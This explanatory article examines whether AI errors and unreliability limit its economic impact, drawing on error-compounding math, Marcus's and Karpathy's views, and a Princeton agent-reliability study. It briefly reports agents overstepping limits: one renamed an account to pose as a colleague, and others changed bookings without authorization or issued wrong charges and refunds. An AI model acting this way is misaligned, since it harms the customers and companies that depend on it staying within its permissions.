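# Unreliability and rare errors as a limit on the economic impact of AI

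## Reliability, rare cases and how small error rates add up

People disagree about how much AI systems' mistakes limit AI's effect on the economy. The debate is mostly about large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, and agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. It also includes driverless cars, an older attempt to replace humans in a job where errors can kill.

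Skeptics argue that AI systems state falsehoods and fail in unusual situations, and that some of these mistakes are hard to spot. Where a mistake is expensive, a business therefore has to check the output before acting on it. So a person stays in the job, and AI speeds up parts of the work without replacing the worker. On this view, while people still have to check most of the work, AI brings ordinary productivity gains. It will transform the economy only when errors become rare enough, however capable the systems are in other ways.

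Several of these links appear in *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026). He writes that models make silly mistakes even on tasks they are good at, that AI can seldom replace a whole worker, and that big change probably needs advances that could be a decade or more away. Fortune (2026) puts him in a "patient" camp with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. It reports that they expect false statements, gaps in capability, and the difficulty of fitting AI into organizations to slow adoption. Only some of these obstacles involve errors, so one can expect slow adoption and still doubt the chain.

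Whether AI that makes rare errors can be transformative depends heavily on the definition. Here, transformative economic impact means a change in growth or work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes a similar definition that Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2016, but its own is stricter, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, unaided. An AI that needs a reviewer fails that test by definition, however much it changes the economy. Whether AI with human reviewers could meet the Industrial Revolution standard remains an open question.

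### The basic terms

Accuracy is the average share of tasks a system gets right. Reliability is whether it works the same way each time, keeps working when conditions change, gives warning before it fails, and limits the damage when it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) drew this division from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in reliability. Suppose two systems each process 90 percent of invoices correctly. If one fails only on handwritten invoices, the firm can send those to a clerk. If the other's errors are random, somebody has to check every invoice.

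Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. "99 percent reliable" means little unless readers know which documents and users the figure covers, and whether a right answer reached by an unauthorized action counts as a success.

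People often count reliability in nines. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so 90 percent success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. For scale, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Pan and colleagues give two examples: a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Such errors are awkward because they look like correct output, as when a made-up reference has an author, a title and a date.

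The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together common, and an edge case is one of those situations. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd invoice and each appears once in a million invoices, then one invoice in a hundred is odd.

Automation means that the AI's output takes effect without a person reviewing it, while augmentation means that a person reviews or directs the output. A system has a human in the loop if a person must check or approve what the AI does. Published figures do not always separate automation from augmentation in the same way. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, classifies samples of their use by the style of the exchange, and counts a conversation as augmentation if the user is learning, iterating on a task or getting feedback. A user who hands over a whole task in one instruction may still read the result closely before using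 it, so figures of this kind are only a rough guide to how much AI output goes unreviewed.

### How errors compound

Most useful work takes many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all N steps correctly with probability p^N. A 100-step task therefore succeeds about 37 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 90 percent of the time if each step is 99.9 percent reliable.

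| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula also gives the length of task that a system can finish. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write it as H = ln(s)/ln(p), where H is the number of steps, p is the success rate per step and s is the desired success rate for the whole task. For a 50 percent chance of success, the task can be about 69 steps long at 99 percent accuracy per step and about 690 at 99.9 percent. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the possible task about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, because a gain that looks trivial on a test of single steps can multiply the length of the tasks a model can do. A skeptic can point out that the same formula allows far fewer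 steps if the whole task must succeed 99 times in 100, with only one step at 99 percent accuracy and about ten at 99.9 percent.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that compounding errors alone can produce a low score on long tasks, so a low score does not by itself show a special weakness at long work. For example, a coding agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80 percent of the time will complete all four only 41 percent of the time, even if the length of the job adds no difficulty.

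In real tasks, though, steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total, then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later turns, except for models that reason at length before answering. *Benchmarking the Residual* describes another test, in which agents fixed 58.9 percent of software bugs when each bug came with correct surrounding code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law, and describes runs as tending either to go well or to go badly wrong. Researchers who don't want to assume a constant error rate use hazard rates, which measure the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no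 failure so far.

### Errors that someone can notice and undo

The p^N formula also assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail. Suppose instead that a software test, a person or the system itself catches nine errors in ten and repairs them before they do harm. This cuts the effective error rate tenfold, which adds one nine to the reliability of each step. If the original error rate is 1 percent per step, reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and a task of a hundred steps succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

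Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a fuller model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing. If errors are never repaired, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25 percent chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60 percent survive. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, but in this example repair raises survival sixfold while the rate of new errors stays the same.

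Some effects of an error remain even after someone notices it. An engineer can reset a test database but can't unsend a message. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, although evidence of the mix-up was on its screen. Going back to an earlier point in its own work would not have restored the account's original name.

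Using a second AI to check the first helps only to the extent that the two fail on different cases. Suppose each system errs on 1 percent of cases, and an error slips through only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, one case in 10,000 slips through. If they err on the same cases, one in 100 does. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying rates in this way without evidence of independence, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

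### One success or every success

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same task can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in settings such as retail and airline customer service. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of tries. Over three tries, its pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. Its pass@3 is 98 percent, because all three tries fail only 1.6 percent of the time.

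The relevant measure of reliability depends on whether there is a way to identify a successful attempt. A programmer with thorough tests can run an agent ten times and keep a version that passes. An airline answering a customer's question needs the first answer to be right, because the customer can't tell which of ten answers is correct.

*τ-bench* estimates pass^k by trying each task n times, finding the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain only successes, and averaging that share over tasks. If a task has four successes in five tries, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40 percent.

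Comparing the two measures can also show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three tries (pass@3) on 54 percent of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times (pass^3) on 31 percent. It never succeeded on 46 percent, and its results varied between tries on the remaining 23 percent. If every task had been equally hard for the model and the tries had been independent, a pass@3 of 54 percent would imply a pass^3 of about 1 percent. Instead, the model got most tasks either always right or always wrong in the test. But three successes are weak evidence that a system is reliable on a task, because a system that fails one time in ten will still pass all three tries 73 percent of the time.

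### When unreviewed use pays

How much reliability a job needs depends on the cost of a mistake. Using AI without review pays when the error rate times the cost of an error is less than the saving per task. If AI saves $20 on a task and an error costs $2,000, the error rate must be below 1 percent, which is 99 percent reliability, or "two nines". If an error costs $200,000, the error rate must be below 0.01 percent, or "four nines".

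People make mistakes too, so only the errors that AI adds should count against it. If a clerk errs on 1 percent of invoices and the AI on 2 percent, the rate to count is 1 percentage point. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies this rule to a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but adds three unnoticed defects per hundred tasks. The tool is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

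Using AI output without review can be profitable and still earn less than having someone check it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule under which review is better than immediate acceptance when the AI's error rate exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If review costs $5 and leaves 0.1 percent of outputs wrong, and an error costs $2,000, review is better at any AI error rate above 0.35 percent. At 1 percent, unreviewed use only breaks even, while reviewed use earns $13 a task, which is the $20 saving minus $5 for the reviewer and $2 for the errors the reviewer misses.

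A firm also has to know its error rate, and establishing a low rate takes many checks. Lijo applies the standard statistical rule that about 3/q checked outputs without a single error are needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below q. That is about 300 outputs for a rate of 1 percent and about 30,000 for 0.01 percent, all on the same kind of task. The arithmetic here treats each task separately, and production in which one bad part ruins the whole product needs a different model.

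### Why rare, severe errors escape averages

Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and they note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An accuracy score gives both kinds the same weight. Suppose one system is right 98 percent of the time and its errors cost $50 each, while another is right 99.99 percent of the time but its errors cost $1 million each. Errors then cost an average of $1 per task with the first system and $100 with the second. If each system saves $20 per task before errors, the first gains $19 per task on average, while the second loses $80 despite being more accurate.

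A trial would probably not reveal this, because the second system has a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without an error. Its owner would then see only the $20,000 in savings. Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1 percent would still have a good average score.

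*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that developers test models on sets many orders of magnitude smaller than the number of requests the models later receive. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will most likely not show up in a test of a thousand, but will occur about a hundred times in a hundred million. The paper proposes measuring how close each test request comes to producing a failure and extrapolating from the requests that come closest. This method can work well when real use resembles the test, but according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks.

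Suppose the long tail contains 10,000 kinds of odd invoice, each making up one in a million invoices. A test of 1,000 invoices will turn up about ten odd ones. If a developer permanently fixes the problems with those ten kinds, the share of all invoices that can still cause trouble falls only from 1 percent to 0.999 percent.

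## The view that current AI cannot become reliable enough

Some skeptics think that AI's errors come from the way today's systems learn, and that bigger versions will therefore keep making them. Gary Marcus has made this argument against neural networks for about thirty years. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Language models are neural networks, and driverless cars use neural networks to recognize objects.

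Marcus has made his case piecemeal, in essays and interviews. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and poorly on cases far from it.
2. The world keeps producing unusual cases.
3. More data and computing power do not close the gap.
4. High-stakes work cannot tolerate the failures that result.
5. Therefore AI will transform that work only after researchers find a different method.

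### Why unfamiliar cases cause trouble

The idea goes back to a 1998 experiment that Marcus described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. Marcus trained small neural networks to output the same number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could handle some new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training examples fitted both "copy the last digit" and "always end in 0" equally well. A person would probably guess the first rule. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling in between their training examples but bad at going beyond them. Researchers call this weakness the out-of-distribution problem.

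In his best-known example, which he gave to Hendrix (2022) in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a Tesla would have hit a person holding a temporary stop sign in the road if the human in the car had not been paying attention. By his account, the system had been trained on pictures of people and pictures of stop signs, but not on pictures of people carrying stop signs, and it couldn't combine the two. A human driver would understand the scene even without having seen one like it before.

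Collecting more pictures is of limited help because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects. A thousand familiar objects make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* makes the same point with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. Any decent training set contains all three, but the right way to drive depends on how they are arranged. A stop sign on a post still applies after a person leaning on the post leaves, while one held by a road worker applies until the worker lowers it. Marcus writes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that complicated domains tend to have more of these surprises.

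Unusual cases keep arising, but how much they matter depends on the job. A company can sometimes avoid them by limiting where and when it uses AI. Marcus himself conceded in 2022 that driverless cars might work in Arizona, in good weather, on well-mapped roads.

### One mechanism for true and false statements

Marcus explains hallucinations in much the same way. He thinks a language model imitates how people use words, and produces true and false sentences by the same process. He told Hendrix about a test of GPT-3, an early language model. The prompt described a thirsty person who adds some grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Nothing in the process compared the sentence with any knowledge about juice. He told Hoffmann that, for the same reason, people can't just tell a model not to hallucinate and expect it to stop.

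If this is right, telling false sentences from true ones requires another source of information. But false sentences need not be common. A thermometer also produces its good and bad readings by a single mechanism, and it can still be accurate enough for most purposes. Experiments are needed to find out how far training can reduce hallucinations.

### What new mathematics does to the argument

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026). The title plays on "stochastic parrots", a 2021 nickname for language models which implied that they only recombine text they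 have seen. Claude had no existing proof of the hypothesis to learn from, so the first premise is false if it means that neural networks can only repeat or slightly vary their training data.

Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not give up the argument. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he credits months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and two resources that other fields lack: Lean, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics already written in Lean. He expects little of this to carry over to medicine, business or robotics, where nobody can formally verify an answer.

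Marcus (2026) had raised another objection in October, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he complained that the company had disclosed nothing about the failure rate, so outsiders could not tell whether the system was a step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean. One can learn little about reliability from a list of successes. This hardly matters in mathematics, because Lean rejects the failed attempts and the proofs that remain are correct. A company that uses AI to negotiate contracts has no such filter, so the failure rate is the main thing it needs to know.

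A narrower version of the premise holds. Neural networks can go far beyond their training data when a dependable check rejects their mistakes, and they do worse without one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, recently found a gap of this kind when it asked models to design new tests of AI, a task with no automatic check. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But this result may reflect the models' weak judgment more than unfamiliar material, so it supports the narrower premise only indirectly.

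The premise is also hard to test, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a case is from the training data. In the experiment with even numbers, Marcus knew in advance what the networks had not seen. This is harder to know for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so people may call a case unfamiliar just because the model failed on it. The premise would then be impossible to disprove.

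### Whether more data and computing power help

Marcus's evidence that scale does not help is mostly historical. He told Hendrix that for decades people had answered his criticisms by asking for more data. By 2022 they had perhaps a million times more, and in his view the systems still had basically the same problem. He said that whether even more data would solve the problem for driverless cars was an empirical question. He later told Freethink, in *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*, that reliability and reasoning remained unsolved despite ten or a hundred times more money.

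The claim that scale alone, meaning more data and computing power with nothing else changed, will not make AI reliable is easily confused with the claim that AI systems of the current kind will not become reliable. Recent progress does not refute the first claim, because developers have changed many things at once, including training methods and the software tools that models can use. Marcus attributes much of the progress to the tools. The second claim is the relevant one for the economy, because a company buying an AI system cares how often it fails, not which component made it better. The second claim does not follow from the first.

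### LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more mathematical argument in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the answer can never return to that set, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the p^N formula with tokens as the steps, so the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. LeCun concluded that this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

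The usual reply is that models can correct their mistakes by writing out their reasoning before they answer and replacing wrong steps they find. This may be why errors that Sinha and colleagues planted in earlier turns did not worsen the performance of the models that reason at length.

If no error does lasting damage, correction can stop the decline. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error, and a model that has made an error has a 25 percent chance per step of fixing it. The probability that the work is correct at a given moment then settles at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or about 96 percent, however long the task is.

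This is too generous if some errors go unnoticed. If a model fixes 99 percent of its errors immediately and never notices the rest, it can feasibly give answers a hundred times longer, but beyond that length the chance of a correct answer again declines exponentially, as LeCun argued.

The Riemann proof is an extreme case. If each of its 17.4 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nothing caught the errors, only about one attempt in 36 million would produce an error-free proof. The proof was error-free because Lean catches practically every error. So LeCun's formula does not set a general limit on systems that write word by word, but it does show why the rate of uncaught errors matters so much on long tasks. That rate depends on how well a model, a tool or a person can check the work.

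### Marcus's objection to time-horizon charts

People who expect rapid change often point to METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos had a horizon of about sixteen hours, which alarmed many commentators. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answers that 50 percent is a low bar, and that a chart built on it does not address reliable performance "at all". METR also publishes an 80 percent version, with much shorter horizons, but he points out that there is no data for 95 or 99 percent. He adds that the tasks are all in software, where automatic checks work well, and that few things that double keep doubling.

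He is right about the level of reliability. If a model's chance of failing were constant throughout a task, a 50 percent horizon of sixteen hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of about five hours, a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes and a 99.9 percent horizon of 83 seconds. The 50 percent horizon would therefore be a poor guide for someone who needs 99.9 percent reliability.

But "at all" goes too far. Under the same assumption, each doubling of the 50 percent horizon also doubles the 99 percent horizon, so the chart would show how fast reliability is improving even though it greatly overstates how reliable models are. The assumption may well be wrong. If a model always fails on a few kinds of short task, its 99 percent horizon might be negligible, and progress on long tasks would not change that. Only measurements at high success rates can show whether the assumption holds.

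Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human working time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty, because one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 30 seconds and another on which it had 20 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) partly supports this. Fithian analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, which makes human time an uneven but still meaningful measure. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

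### How much failure high-stakes work can tolerate

Marcus told Hendrix that a bad Amazon recommendation costs the customer $20, but a patient may suffer if a system that reads medical images can't handle dirt on a slide. In an interview that Packt published, he said that more data might get cars in Manhattan to 99.99 percent accuracy, which would still be much worse than human drivers. Whether that is right depends on what the percentage measures. One failure per 10,000 miles is clearly too many, because a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have about one a year. One failure per 10,000 trips would be a much better record.

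The premise holds for work in which AI acts alone and mistakes are serious, but it does not cover work in which mistakes are minor or a person checks the output. Marcus's own example of good practice is a nine-hour Boeing 747 flight with the autopilot on for most of the way and a human crew in the cockpit. He offers it as a reason to keep humans in the loop, but it also shows a machine doing most of the flying in a job where failure can kill hundreds of people. Even if high-stakes work needs people, concluding that AI will not transform the economy also requires assuming that unsupervised high-stakes work is a large part of what a transformation would require.

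### The different method

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* illustrates the combination with the English past tense. People learn irregular forms such as "sang" and "went" from examples, and can also apply the rule "add -ed" to a verb they have never heard, as in "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". A calculator can likewise multiply two numbers nobody has multiplied before. Marcus thinks a driverless car should have a general rule against running into big things, so that its safety does not depend on whether its training data included a truck lying on its side.

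Rules solve only part of the problem. A rule against hitting big things helps only if the car detects the big thing, and a neural network usually does the detecting. In the crash that Marcus discusses, involving an overturned double trailer, the engineer Phil Koopman concluded that the system had failed to identify what was in front of it.

Marcus says the new method has begun to arrive. In April 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance in AI since the language model. Leaked source code had shown that a central part of it was an ordinary 3,167-line program full of if-then rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus takes this as vindication, because Anthropic had combined a neural network with rules, as he had long advised. He calls it only a first step, and says that trustworthy AI also needs better knowledge, reasoning and models of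 how the world works.

This makes his conclusion less pessimistic than it sounds. If Claude Code counts as a hybrid, then companies that build language models are already working on the alternative, and transformation doesn't have to wait for them to abandon their approach. The label "hybrid" is also very broad, since almost every commercial AI product surrounds its neural network with ordinary code. The claim that neural networks can't become reliable on their own therefore applies to few of the systems that businesses use.

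### A ceiling or a delay

Marcus has not changed his basic view. In December 2026 he told an audience in Dubai that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, and that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2027, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He has conceded some smaller points. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admits that AI companies' high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, and that there is "an argument that things are improving", though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

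In 2022, Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Writing a new proof in Lean is a slightly different task, but after the Riemann result it would be surprising if this forecast held for three more years. Progress in mathematics does not affect some of his other forecasts, such as the one that AI would not be able to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

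In the same letter, he says that unusual cases are not "a literally unsolvable problem". Even then, he was claiming only that methods like deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would probably not be enough to handle them. *AI's Reliability Gap* separates two claims that a skeptic has to defend, that AI is unreliable now and that it will remain so. The second claim could be true because the method has a limit on its reliability that developers can't overcome, or because it has no such limit but improves slowly.

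Suppose a system fails on 5 percent of tasks and a job requires a failure rate of 0.01 percent. The failure rate must fall by a factor of 500, which takes about nine halvings. That would take about three years if the rate halves every four months, and about 27 years if it halves every three years. The slower pace would support the skeptics' timeline and the faster one would contradict it, though neither assumes a ceiling on reliability.

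If current systems have a ceiling on reliability and can't get their failure rate below 1 percent, they will never be ready for a job that requires a lower rate, but they will still be reliable enough for any job that can tolerate failures 2 percent of the time. AI will be able to do the harder job only when somebody finds a better method, which Marcus told Hoffmann could happen tomorrow or take a decade or more. A ceiling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion that transformation is far off. That conclusion requires slow progress, either in improving current systems or in replacing them. In November 2026 Marcus said that reliability may not improve fast enough, which is a claim about the pace of progress, but he didn't estimate that pace.

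## The view that reliability will improve, but slowly

Other skeptics expect AI to become dependable enough for most jobs eventually, but they think each improvement takes so much work that years pass between an impressive demonstration and a system a business can run unsupervised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on driverless cars from 2017 to 2022, has given a rough figure for the pace of improvement.

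### The march of nines

In October 2025 Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Going from 99 to 99.9 percent success takes as much work as going from 90 to 99 percent. Karpathy calls this a "march of nines". He said that in about five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

That is 20 to 30 months per nine. At this pace, a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time today would reach 99.99 percent in five to seven and a half years, and 99.999 percent in roughly seven to ten. These figures are only illustrative, because Karpathy was recalling a single project, wasn't sure whether it had covered two nines or three, and didn't say what the percentages measured.

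Reliability could improve more slowly than it would if each nine took the same amount of work. Karpathy said that a product runs into "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching" once it leaves the demonstration stage. If developers had to find and patch these one at a time, each nine would be harder than the last, because failures become rarer. A system that fails on 1 percent of tasks produces ten failures to study in every 1,000 tasks, while one that fails on 0.01 percent takes 100,000 tasks to produce ten. The work per nine can stay constant only if failures become easier to collect or each fix covers many cases.

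Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later nines can take less time. Suppose a nine takes two years at today's level of effort. Three nines then take six years if effort stays the same, but only about two and a half if effort doubles every year. Someone can therefore accept Karpathy's rule and still expect fast progress if they think AI companies will keep spending more or AI will take over much of the work.

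Karpathy limited the rule to jobs in which failure has severe consequences. He said many jobs may not be like that, but he put serious programming in the same class as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

In the same interview, he estimated that it would take about a decade before a company could use an agent as it uses an employee or an intern. He based this estimate on the abilities agents lacked rather than on counting nines of reliability. He said agents were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer well, and could not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but hard, and said that after some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me". According to Fortune (2025), he described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

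### Whether driving is a good guide

One of Patel's objections was that driverless cars took so long partly because developers had to teach them to recognize objects and to have some common sense, such as understanding a person who waves them down the road. He said language models already have much of this, so putting one into a new job might resemble moving a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that language models are more general, but said they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

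Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy granted this, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He added that AI at work will still face questions of law, insurance and public acceptance, as driverless cars have. These questions would slow adoption even if the AI made no mistakes.

One of Patel's points counts against AI. A driver who makes a serious mistake every seven years is fairly safe. But an agent writes code constantly, so even if it were as careful as a person per line of code, it would make mistakes much more often. If it wrote in a month what a programmer writes in seven years, a mistake that the programmer makes once in seven years would come every month. The damage per unit of useful work would be the same, though, so the higher frequency matters mainly when a single failure can bring down something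 that all the work depends on.

The objection about common sense matters most to the pace. If each job needs its own slow work to add one nine of reliability after another, as driving did, the economy will change one job at a time. If a better general model adds a nine to thousands of jobs at once, the cost per job is small even if the total cost is enormous.

### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy changed his mind about programming agents within months. In January 2026 he wrote that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to the AI news site The Decoder. In February he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His example was a dashboard for analyzing video, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.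 An agent built it in 30 minutes from a plain-English description, solving problems along the way. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

Karpathy still had reservations, saying that agents need human direction, judgment and oversight. In an April 2026 talk, summarized in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that reading the code agents produce sometimes gives him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it is bloated, repetitive and brittle. In one of his projects, an agent matched customers' payment accounts to their Google accounts by email address, which failed when a customer used two different addresses.

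These remarks weaken his estimate of a decade, at least for programming, but they are compatible with the march of nines. An agent that goes from usually failing to usually succeeding has reached its first nine of reliability, which is enough to transform programming if a programmer reviews its work. The mismatched accounts are an example of the unusual cases an agent must handle to reach later nines.

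Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model gets its core knowledge and abilities. If such teams succeed, the same amount of work for each additional nine of reliability will take less time than it did at Tesla.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

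Karpathy's rule comes from experience. The main measurements behind the view that reliability will improve slowly come from a study that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

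The Princeton team used two sets of tasks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files, at three levels of difficulty. In the airline tasks, the agent talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

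Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, although rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers can still change the result. They also had a model reword each task in five ways. In further runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, or changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, the agent had to state how confident it was that it had succeeded. A language model checked the runs for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorization.

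The team turned the results into twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user words the request differently |
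| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. Three successes in five give only 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

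Two agents with 60 percent accuracy can therefore get very different scores. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds on 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails on the rest, but 0.04 if it succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task.

Most of the robustness metrics are ratios. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of tasks in their original wording and on 72 percent after rewording, its score is 72/80, or 0.9. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is scored separately.

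### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which tests customer service tasks, and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that customer service is more structured and therefore easier to do the same way each time, though they say differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

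Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably. The newest models also broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. The researchers think this is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

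Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This would be strange in a person, since a clerk who can work around a broken database would not normally be confused by "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

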